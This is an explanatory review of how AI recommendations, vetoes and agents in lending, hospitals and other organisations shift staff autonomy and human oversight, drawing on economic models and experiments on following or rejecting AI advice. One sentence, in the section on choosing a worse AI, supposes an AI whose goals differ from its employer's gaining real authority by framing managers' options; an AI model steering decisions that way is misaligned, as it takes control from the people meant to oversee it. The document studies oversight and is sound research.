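# How AI in organisational decisions affects the professional autonomy of staff and human oversight

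## What professional autonomy and human oversight mean when AI advises or decides

Professional autonomy is the freedom of trained staff to use their own judgement in deciding how to handle a case and what to conclude. Human oversight means that people check what an AI system recommends or does and have the power to change or stop it. The two have become hard to discuss separately because many organisations now give staff an AI output to work from and rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes. For example, lenders use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to analyse scans, and welfare offices, courts and employers use it to rank the people they deal with.

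### Professional autonomy

The sociologist Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Controlling the work means deciding what it is, how to do it and who evaluates it. Professional work requires discretionary judgement, as a craft does, but also abstract knowledge learned in schools. Freidson's later book, *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, contrasts this arrangement with two alternatives, control by the market and control by management.

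Few professionals have ever had full autonomy. Most work for a salary, and Freidson pointed out that lawyers in the most prestigious firms have less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers do, because large corporate clients dictate much of the work. AI therefore increases or reduces an autonomy that was already partial.

It also applies to people with a weaker claim to the title of professional, such as benefit clerks. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued that the individual decisions of police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers add up to the policy of their agency. These workers have discretion, which is the range of choices that rules, systems and superiors leave open to a person in a particular decision. More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion. In Lipsky's account, welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often,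 that staff could only apply them selectively. Federal civil-rights officers had so many duties for their resources that they set their own priorities.

These two accounts suggest that staff may control three things: method, conclusion and attention. Consider a bank's credit officer who handles loans to small businesses. Control over method means choosing whether to visit a bakery that wants a new oven, which accounts to ask for and how much weight to give a bad year. Control over the conclusion means deciding whether to lend, how much and on what terms. Control over attention means deciding which applications to open first and which deserve an afternoon instead of five minutes. Lipsky discusses attention in a chapter on rationing, where he argues that demand for free public goods has no theoretical limit, so agencies will find ways to ration them. A bank could leave every loan decision to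 the officer and still take away control over attention by sending over only the files that software has flagged.

Reducing staff discretion does not always harm customers. Lipsky describes reformers who limit discretion at one time and widen it at another, trying to balance flexibility for unusual cases with equal treatment for everyone. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) notes that wide discretion also makes staff harder to monitor by a common standard.

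A person can also keep the right to make a decision but lose control of it. Economists call the official right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by Aghion and Tirole, builds this distinction into a model of how organisations work. Real authority usually goes to whoever holds the information. A manager who signs every file that a trusted officer puts forward keeps formal authority but leaves real authority with the officer. The officer can lose real authority in the same way by signing decisions that a credit score has settled, because control then passes to the people who chose the data and the cut-off. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns risk into a probability and opportunity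 into an eligibility threshold. In the bakery's case, somebody has defined "creditworthy" before the officer considers the application.

### Four ways AI enters a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A single system can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully. Decisions in organisations can conveniently be grouped into four arrangements, according to how far the system gets before a person becomes involved.

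In the mildest form, AI filters or summarises the material. For example, software condenses the bakery's bank statements and tax returns into a page of text, or sorts the queue of applications. The officer still decides the conclusion and most of the method, but has less control over what to look at and sees less of the evidence. If the summary omits the roadworks that closed the street for half of last year, the officer cannot allow for them without opening the original file.

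AI may instead make a recommendation, which is an output that proposes a decision, such as a score, a ranking or a suggested action. For example, a loan officer's screen may show "refuse" next to an applicant's default risk. The officer can agree with the recommendation or override it by making a different final decision. The officer keeps formal authority over the decision, but their autonomy in practice depends largely on procedural details, such as whether the bank requires a written reason for every override but none for agreement.

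In a third arrangement, the system decides, but a human can veto the decision. The refusal goes out the next morning unless the officer stops it. Doing nothing has the same effect as agreeing, so the officer controls the conclusion only in the files he or she opens, and on a busy day some may go unopened.

Lastly, the bank may use an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The agent writes to the bakery for missing accounts, searches the company register, drafts the offer and sends it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user of such a system. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and direction but may be unable to take over or edit the result.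 The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. A credit officer in the approver's role can accept or refuse certain steps but has little say in what the agent does between them. Feng and colleagues warn that people in this position may disengage and approve without care.

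They also argue that the role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. A bank whose officers only approve has therefore chosen that, and could have chosen otherwise. Tests of the software will not reveal which choice an employer made: according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. ("Autonomy" in this literature means the software's independence of its user, and more of it often leaves less professional autonomy.)

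The four arrangements run from less automation to more, but officers' real authority need not follow the same order. An officer who reads only the summary may have less authority than a colleague who uses a veto well. Software can also narrow discretion without playing any part in the loan decision. Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. A program that assigns files, times each one and ranks officers by output takes over attention and much of method. It also affects the evaluation of the work, which Freidson counted as part of professional control.

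### Human oversight and the levels at which it sits

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. On this account, an organisation has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers, who may work at any level of the organisation, monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong. They succeed if harm becomes less likely and less severe. What the law requires of them is a separate question.

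Some checks cover the system before anyone uses it. The bank tests the credit model on past loans, compares its errors across groups of applicants, sets the cut-off and rules out certain kinds of loan. Other checks cover single decisions, as when the officer looks at the bakery's file and asks whether "refuse" makes sense. Neither kind of check can replace the other, because a test on past loans contains no information about this year's roadworks, and an officer who sees one file at a time cannot tell that the model refuses too many applicants from one district. Someone has to look at many decisions together while the system is running to catch that pattern. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs, and add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts.

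Their example from radiology shows how oversight can spread through an organisation. A radiologist spots a false finding by the AI tool and corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns across patients, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. A bank has the same levels of oversight. Front-line staff check individual loans. Line managers sample those staff's decisions and also set the targets that determine how long a check can take. Senior executives choose which decisions the model may be used for and how many people will monitor it. The board approves the level of risk, asks for evidence that the checks work, and can end the use of the system.

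*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the common phrases for human involvement, which fit roughly onto this ladder. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system at all. Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

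### Why an overseer needs autonomy

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. Causal power means being able to take an action that changes the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose that action and follow through, and it fails when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

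For a credit officer, this is close to a list of what professional autonomy consists of. If the credit committee always reverses an officer's overrides, the officer has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", like a stop button that does not work. An officer who has never assessed a business without a score may not know enough to see when one is wrong. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting recommendations quickly rather than examining them critically. In all these cases the bank can truthfully say that a person reviews each loan, even though the review changes nothing. The officer is still responsible for harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

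Time is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Offices with a backlog face similar time pressure. The workshops were an exercise in interface design, so they are evidence of how the task felt, not of how many errors participants missed.

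An organisation can oversee an AI system through committees and audits even when its front-line staff have almost no freedom, and this may be the better method for errors that only show up across many cases. Staff who have plenty of freedom may also use it badly. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich proposes that decision makers who know they do this commit in advance to deferring to the AI. This is a serious argument where the system is known to be more accurate, but it leaves open who would notice when the system meets a kind of case it handles badly, which is the situation oversight exists for. Freedom, time and skill are best seen as necessary for checking individual decisions, but not as a guarantee that staff will check them well.

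### Adherence, override and the loss of skill

The usual statistic is the adherence rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. The override rate is the share in which it does not. Both are easy to compute from a log but are often misread, because they do not measure whether the decisions were right. Suppose the credit model issues 200 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 10. Another overrides 10 sound recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones. Both have an adherence rate of 95%, but the first officer makes no mistakes and the second makes 20.

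The second officer's two errors are known as automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The same person can show both. The log may not contain the facts needed to identify either error. Accepting a mistaken recommendation was automation bias only if something in the file could have revealed the mistake. A bank also learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether refused applicants would have, so it can often judge only the decisions to lend. Sterz and colleagues find mixed results in earlier research on oversight, with people missing system errors in some settings and catching them in others.

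Even among skilled staff, the override rate does not show how much good the overrides do. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) models a front-line worker who has a limited number of overrides to use over a fixed period. The best policy is to override when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold, which changes with circumstances. If every possible improvement doubles in size, the threshold doubles too, and the worker overrides the same share of cases. For a broad family of distributions, the override rate therefore depends on the shape of the distribution of improvements and not on their size. In Pokharel's data, override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which suggests that they also depend on how many overrides staff have left.

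All of this can change over time, for example through deskilling, the loss of skill that follows when people stop exercising a judgement that a system now makes for them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) states that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising work that the AI now does. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 radiation-oncology professionals and administrators through the first year of an AI planning tool. Planning became 15% faster and confidence rose, but after some months a specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly." This is testimony rather than a measured decline in skill, but if it is accurate, a rising adherence rate could mean either that the tool has improved or that its overseers have got worse.

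### What each kind of evidence can show

Freidson complained in 1989 that researchers knew a fair amount about professional associations and schools but far less about the work professionals do, and he called for outsiders to observe it. Research on AI at work now draws on several kinds of evidence, which are suited to different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
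|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | When it would pay an organisation to leave decisions with staff, under stated assumptions | Whether employers and staff behave that way |
| Experiments | Whether a recommendation changes decisions, because researchers control who sees it and often know the right answer | What happens after years of use, under ordinary workloads |
| Records of deployed systems | How often staff accept or override in real cases | Why they did so and, often, whether they were right |
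| Surveys | How much autonomy workers feel they have, across many jobs | Whether AI caused the feeling, and what workers actually do |
| Workplace interviews and observation | How staff use, question or work around a system | How common the same behaviour is elsewhere |
| Evidence on managers and executives | Whether AI also changes judgement higher up, and who there answers for oversight | What happens in meetings that researchers cannot attend |
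| Inquiries and court rulings | How oversight failed in one case, from documents and testimony | How often oversight works, since success rarely leads to an inquiry |

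## Economic models of who decides when AI is available

An employer with the right to make every decision may still do better by leaving some to staff. The usual economic explanation is that people investigate a case more carefully when they expect not to be overruled. Several models of AI in organisations start from this idea and show what changes when software can also investigate the case.

### Why superiors leave decisions to subordinates

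In the model of Aghion and Tirole, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth. Each can try to find out, and more effort makes success more likely, but both dislike effort. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The two people's interests partly overlap, so the subordinate's favourite project is worth something to the superior, though usually less than her own favourite.

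Suppose the superior has formal authority. If her investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite project whatever the subordinate proposes. If it fails, he has real authority, because she approves his proposal, which is better than nothing, while her own pick might be a disaster. A superior with too many matters to look into will approve many proposals she would have rejected had she known more. Aghion and Tirole count such overload and urgent deadlines among the things that give subordinates real authority.

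A superior's ignorance also encourages initiative, because a subordinate has less reason to investigate when he expects a well-informed superior to overrule him. The superior can promise not to interfere by transferring formal authority to him. This increases his effort, but she gives up control over the choice.

It follows that organisations should keep the decisions they know well from experience and delegate those that matter little to them and a lot to staff. It also follows that the more a subordinate trusts his superior to choose well for him, the stronger the case for centralising, because he would not work very hard even if the decision were his. A subordinate whose interests differ from his superior's also has a reason to keep information to himself, since she could use it to overrule him. A bank that asks its credit officers to write down what they know about local businesses, so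 that software can use it, may find them reluctant for the same reason.

### What changes when an AI can investigate

A bank's head office could not investigate every bakery's loan, and this protected its officers' real authority. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the superior's costly investigation with an AI that finds the employer's best option with probability E and costs nothing extra to use. Staff investigate with effort e, which is also their probability of success. The employer values its own best option at 1 and the staff's preferred option at α. Staff value their preferred option at 1 and the employer's best option at β. The employer first decides who has the final say, and staff then choose how much effort to make.

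When staff have the final say, they take their own option if they have found one and otherwise accept the AI's. The employer's expected payoff is then eα + (1 − e)E. When the AI has the final say, its option is used if it has one, and the staff's option is used only if it doesn't. The expected payoff is then E + (1 − E)eα.

Effort depends on what staff gain by succeeding. When staff decide, success gives them a payoff of 1 instead of the βE they could expect from the AI. When the AI decides, success gives them 1 only in the share 1 − E of cases where the AI has found nothing. Suppose effort e lowers their payoff by e²/2, so that a little more effort lowers it at the rate e. Staff then choose e = 1 − βE when they decide and e = 1 − E when the AI does. Unless β is 1, they put in less effort when the AI decides, which Athey and colleagues liken to falling asleep at the wheel.

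Suppose a credit officer's preferred loans are worth 0.8 to the bank (α) and the AI's choices are worth 0.5 to the officer (β).

| Arrangement | Officer's effort | Bank's payoff | Officer's payoff, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| E = 0.6, officer decides | 0.7 | 0.740 | 0.545 |
| E = 0.6, AI decides | 0.4 | 0.728 | 0.380 |
| E = 0.8, officer decides | 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.580 |
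| E = 0.8, AI decides | 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.420 |

An AI that finds the best option in 60% of cases leaves the bank worse off than no AI at all, whoever decides. The officer who keeps full authority still works less, and the AI does not make up the difference. At 80% the bank does best by moving authority to the AI, and the officer's effort falls to 0.2. The AI makes a better decision maker than the officer once E passes two-thirds, but it beats having no AI only above 0.75. (The working paper also prints a simplified condition for comparing the two, which appears to have the ratio of efforts upside down. Anyone checking these figures should start from the payoff equations.)

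In this example, the bank should do without the AI below 0.75 and let it decide above 0.75. Having the AI recommend and a person decide, as many organisations say they do, is never the bank's best choice.

This result is fragile, however, because it assumes that an officer without AI always finds a good option. If effort costs twice as much, the officer working alone succeeds only half the time and the bank gets 0.40. An AI with E = 0.6 then raises the bank's payoff to 0.670 if the officer decides and 0.664 if the AI does, so the bank does best when the AI advises and the officer decides. The two-thirds threshold for moving authority does not change. The value of an AI adviser therefore depends heavily on how well staff performed without it, while the threshold depends on how closely the interests of the bank and the officer align. If the officer's choices are worth 0.9 to the bank instead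 of 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.875. If the AI's choices are worth 0.7 to the officer instead of 0.5, it falls to 0.4. This is again Aghion and Tirole's point about trust, since officers who like what the AI chooses lose authority to it at a lower E.

Compared with having no AI, the officer at E = 0.8 is better off with an AI adviser and worse off with an AI decision maker, so staff could sensibly welcome a system as an adviser but resist it as a decision maker. Moving authority from the officer to the AI raises the bank's payoff by 0.032 and lowers the officer's by 0.16. If both payoffs are in money and the bank has to make up the officer's loss in wages, the move leaves the bank worse off. Athey and colleagues set aside the need for compensation by assuming that staff never leave.

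The model makes predictions that an employer could test with its own records. As the AI improves, staff should spend less time on each case, even where they keep the final say. Researchers have since tested this prediction on recruiters. The adherence rate, or how often staff accept the AI's recommendation, should also rise. An officer with the final say accepts the recommendation only after finding nothing better, which happens in 30% of cases at E = 0.6 and 40% at E = 0.8. A rise in the recorded rate would then mean only that the officer has been searching less for alternatives.

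### Choosing a worse AI on purpose

Athey and colleagues ask whether an employer always wants the most accurate AI available, since a better AI can reduce staff effort. They distinguish four types. Replacement AI has the final say, and the employer wants it to be as accurate as possible, with the aim of eventually doing without staff. Augmentation AI advises staff who have the final say. The employer benefits from improving it because staff interests are close to the employer's and a better AI barely changes their effort. Unreliable AI has the final say, but the employer keeps it less accurate than it could be so that staff keep investigating. Antagonistic AI advises staff who have the final say, but it is biased towards options they dislike so that they work harder to avoid relying on it.

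In the bank example, the bank never gains from deliberately weakening its AI. Its payoff first falls as E rises and then climbs, so it should have either no AI or the best one. Weakening the AI can help if the officer's effort drops suddenly as E rises. Suppose each unit of effort costs a flat 0.3 and the AI has the final say. The officer then makes full effort while E is below 0.7 and none above it. The bank's payoff is almost 0.94 with an AI just below that threshold, but only 0.90 with one that succeeds 90% of the time. However, a bank that knowingly used the worse credit model would have to justify that choice, and the theory leaves out both customers and regulators.

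A more basic assumption is that the AI's goals match the employer's exactly. If they do not, a system that frames managers' options can gain real authority over the decision, according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). Managers are then in the same position as an officer who signs off on a decision that a credit score has already settled.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the local knowledge needed for good decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this still holds once AI can record such knowledge and process it in bulk. They consider AI that can do all human cognitive work.

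Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Whoever owns a café and its ovens controls how they are used. Each party decides how much to invest in things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They later divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the possible combinations of partners. A manager who owns the café could earn something without headquarters, so has more reason to invest. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

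The comparison between central and local ownership depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The second, α, is the share of the yield with headquarters and one café that the manager could get alone, and is unrelated to the α in the bank example. Central ownership adds λ/6 to the manager's incentive to invest and local ownership adds 1/6 + α/2, so central ownership adds more when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get 20% of the one-café yield alone, joint direction has to make the investment more than 1.6 times as productive, and at 50% it has to make it more than 2.5 times as productive. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so centralisation is certain to be more efficient when this condition holds. It can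 also be more efficient when the condition fails.

This analysis does not apply if the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters cannot make use of the ovens without somebody who knows what to bake, so owning both cafés gives it no advantage in dealing with either manager. Local ownership is then better however large λ is. AI turns the manager's knowledge into records and model weights that headquarters can own, so the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

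AI also raises the number of sites that headquarters can handle. If all managers are alike and headquarters can handle K of N sites, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, λ must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that local managers will lose autonomy. A salaried credit officer, however, does not own the branch and has no income from it to fall back on. The conclusion therefore extends to salaried staff only if employers assign decision rights for the same reasons that determine who should own assets. This seems plausible, but the model does not prove it.

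Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is suggestive, and most of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder said openly that the company had taken decisions away from the shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of US retailing has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence, since a large chain can still leave its managers plenty of discretion. A better test, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose, is whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise decisions. Managers' own reports of their autonomy would also be relevant.

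*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that in firms that have begun to centralise, job autonomy will fall for most roles as the firms' AI becomes more effective and they gather more data, but not for roles directly involved in managing the AI. This prediction is drawn from existing theories and is not a mathematical result, but it is a reason for researchers to examine differences between jobs as well as the average effect.

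Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why decisions might stay with people or local systems. People still have an advantage in reading faces and voices, handling rare cases with little data, and knowing unusual tastes. Turbulent periods may favour whoever can react on the spot. Laws and professional licences may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel and no contract covers everything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the human advantages to shrink as AI improves.

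In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that this argument rests on an assumption about which way knowledge will flow. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the skills of headquarters, making it possible to forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to need a department, and that its use is spreading quickly, with 40% of US adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024. He also warns that wider access would help people who want to misuse it.

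Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge could also move outwards from the centre, though they expect centralisation where coordination matters enough. The reply is a convincing criticism of that forecast, but many of its examples concern independent businesses, such as sellers on Shopify. With AI, a credit officer may become able to run a small lender but still have less discretion inside a large one. A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by checking whether access rights now let branch staff use head office's analysis or let head office use what the branches know, and which of the two then makes the decision.

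### Routine cases and exceptions

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study who handles which problems, leaving out conflicts of interest. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". If workers can solve 80% of problems and each request for help takes a tenth of a solver's working time, one solver can support 50 workers.

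The effect of AI depends on its level of knowledge and on whether it can work autonomously or only give advice. An autonomous AI with a worker's knowledge takes over routine production and pushes people towards handling exceptions. One with a solver's knowledge becomes a source of help for the least knowledgeable workers and pushes some human solvers back into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. An AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get help without facing competition from it, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. A rule that limits AI to advice would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

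These results depend on the assumptions that computing power is abundant and that everyone can see how much everyone else knows. Researchers could use job records to test the main prediction, by checking whether staff spend more of their time on exceptions after an AI takes over routine work, and less after it starts to solve the exceptions. Staff who handle more of the difficult cases do not necessarily have more autonomy, since a bank can regulate those cases closely too.

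### Paying people to check

Human oversight exists because real AI systems can give wrong answers that look right, but these models hardly account for the harm such mistakes cause. In the basic version of Athey and colleagues' model, the AI either finds the best option or offers nothing. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an unsolved problem produces no output.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied how to pay people to catch AI errors. They found that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating the people who oversee it can become harder and more expensive, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and an overseer who makes effort e catches an error with probability e, at a personal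 cost of e²/2. If the employer pays R for every correct final decision, effort makes a difference only when the AI has erred, so the overseer chooses e = pR. To keep effort at one half, the employer must pay 5 per correct decision when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, including random spot checks of ordinary cases, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

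Their remedy is to plant some cases in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and pay overseers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is 10, effort is again one half, however accurate the AI is on the other cases, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per case. This resembles Athey and colleagues' unreliable AI, but the deliberate errors are few and the bank knows where they are. The remedy works only if overseers cannot spot the planted cases. The theory also assumes that overseers check because they are paid to. An officer who would be ashamed to refuse a loan to a sound bakery may check without a bonus, in which case the problem is smaller than the theorem implies. An employer could test this by comparing how many genuine errors overseers catch with and without planted cases as the AI improves.

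Checking also takes skill. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), staff can do a task themselves, pass it to the AI unchecked, or pass it on and check the result. In the main example, staff succeed in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%. People who are slow at the task and bad at checking still hand it over unchecked, because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding the extra errors. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, some faster workers start doing the same, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The switch is abrupt in the basic model because a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. It becomes gradual if the model adds a penalty for heavy delegation. Rewarding checks that the employer can observe makes cases where AI lowers the success rate rarer.

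Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model using records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, and took about a third less time with AI. Data from one clinician cannot confirm the theory, but larger datasets could show whether staff who are poor at finding errors are more likely to accept AI output without checking it.

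Even a person with no employer to please can make a worse decision after receiving good advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives AI advice, interprets it correctly, decides how much more information to gather when gathering it takes effort, and then acts. The advice never lowers the expected quality of the decision when there are only two possibilities, such as a borrower repaying or not, but it can when there are three. In one example, a treatment helps severe patients a lot and low-risk patients a little but harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing even though further tests would have improved the choice. As the advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better, like the bank's payoffs in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues count only the quality of the decision, not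 the effort the doctor saves. Experimenters could test the mechanism by showing the advice to some people at the start and to others only after they have finished gathering information.

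## Laboratory and online experiments on following or rejecting AI advice

Suppose a bank's credit model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a loan officer reviews them all. She corrects 40 of the errors but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, which is 45. The bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions, five more than if it had followed the model, even though her override rate of 8.5% looks like active oversight.

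A bank can rarely measure what share of the AI's errors a reviewer catches (c) or what share of its correct recommendations she reverses (r), but experimenters can, because they choose cases with known answers. If the AI's error rate is p, the error rate after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r, so the review reduces errors only if c is greater than r(1 − p)/p. In the table, r is 5% throughout.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors left if the reviewer catches 20% | Errors left if she catches 40% | Errors left if she catches 80% | Catch rate needed to break even |
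|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 160 | 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 125 | 105 | 65 | 45% |
| 50 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 57.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 51.5 | Impossible |

An officer who reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, catches 40% of the errors and reverses 5% of the correct recommendations would cut a poor model's errors from 200 to 160, but raise an excellent model's from 10 to more than 55. If the AI errs in fewer than about 4.8% of cases, a reviewer with the same 5% reversal rate adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every AI error. She therefore has to become much more selective about reversals as the AI improves. With 10 errors in 1,000 cases and a catch rate of 40%, she avoids increasing the total only if she reverses no more than four of the 990 correct recommendations.

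These sums give every error equal weight. If each of the 40 errors the officer caught would have cost the bank twice as much as each of the 45 she made, her catches would outweigh her mistakes. The case for human oversight often rests on catching such rare, serious errors. The sums also assume that both rates are fixed, but the rates depend on what information the reviewer has that the AI lacks.

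An online hiring game shows the same pattern in real decisions. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people each make 25 decisions about fictitious applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information, used well, gave the right answer 76% of the time. Participants without advice were right in 69.5% of cases. Those who saw the algorithm's best guess were right in 76.2%, almost the same as the algorithm alone, even though they overrode a fifth of its recommendations. Since the only choices were to hire or not, every override either corrected an error or created one, so the two must have been about equally common. This implies that participants corrected roughly 41% of the algorithm's errors and reversed about 13%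 of its correct recommendations.

### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known experiments on rejecting good advice used simple statistical formulas and predate today's language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) let people choose between a model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. In the first of five studies, 361 participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done. Some first went through 15 practice cases, with feedback on their own forecasts, the model's or both, while the others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in the next ten cases.

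The model forecast the students' results more accurately than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 between forecasts and results, against 0.16 for the participants. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when participants forecast airline passenger numbers, with almost twice the model's error, and when they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

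The reason appears to be that people lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only its results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Most people who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it, which suggests that people were reacting to the mistakes they saw rather than to a general dislike of algorithms.

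Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting school pupils' percentile scores in maths was off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment allowed. The share who chose the model was 47% with no adjustment, 71% with up to 10 points, 71% with up to 5 and 68% with up to 2. The groups allowed to make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

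People in the two-point group who chose the model changed its forecasts by an average of 1.33 points, far less than its typical error. They wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly minded how little they had. An employer can therefore get staff to accept a good model by letting them make small adjustments. This also makes acceptance poor evidence of autonomy. A bank could let loan officers change a credit score by two points and find them content, even though it had moved almost all authority to the model.

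Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. The average weight on advice, meaning the share of the distance from first guess to advice that people moved, was 45% when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's (for example, a move from 143 to 152 pounds) and 30% when it was attributed to other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers whom they asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

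Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgement, whereas Logg and colleagues compared it with advice from other people. People tend to overrate their own judgement and discount all advice, so they can prefer an algorithm to another adviser and still prefer their own judgement to both. The participants' experience also differed, because Logg's had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants could move their answers part of the way towards the advice, while most of Dietvorst's had to accept or reject it outright.

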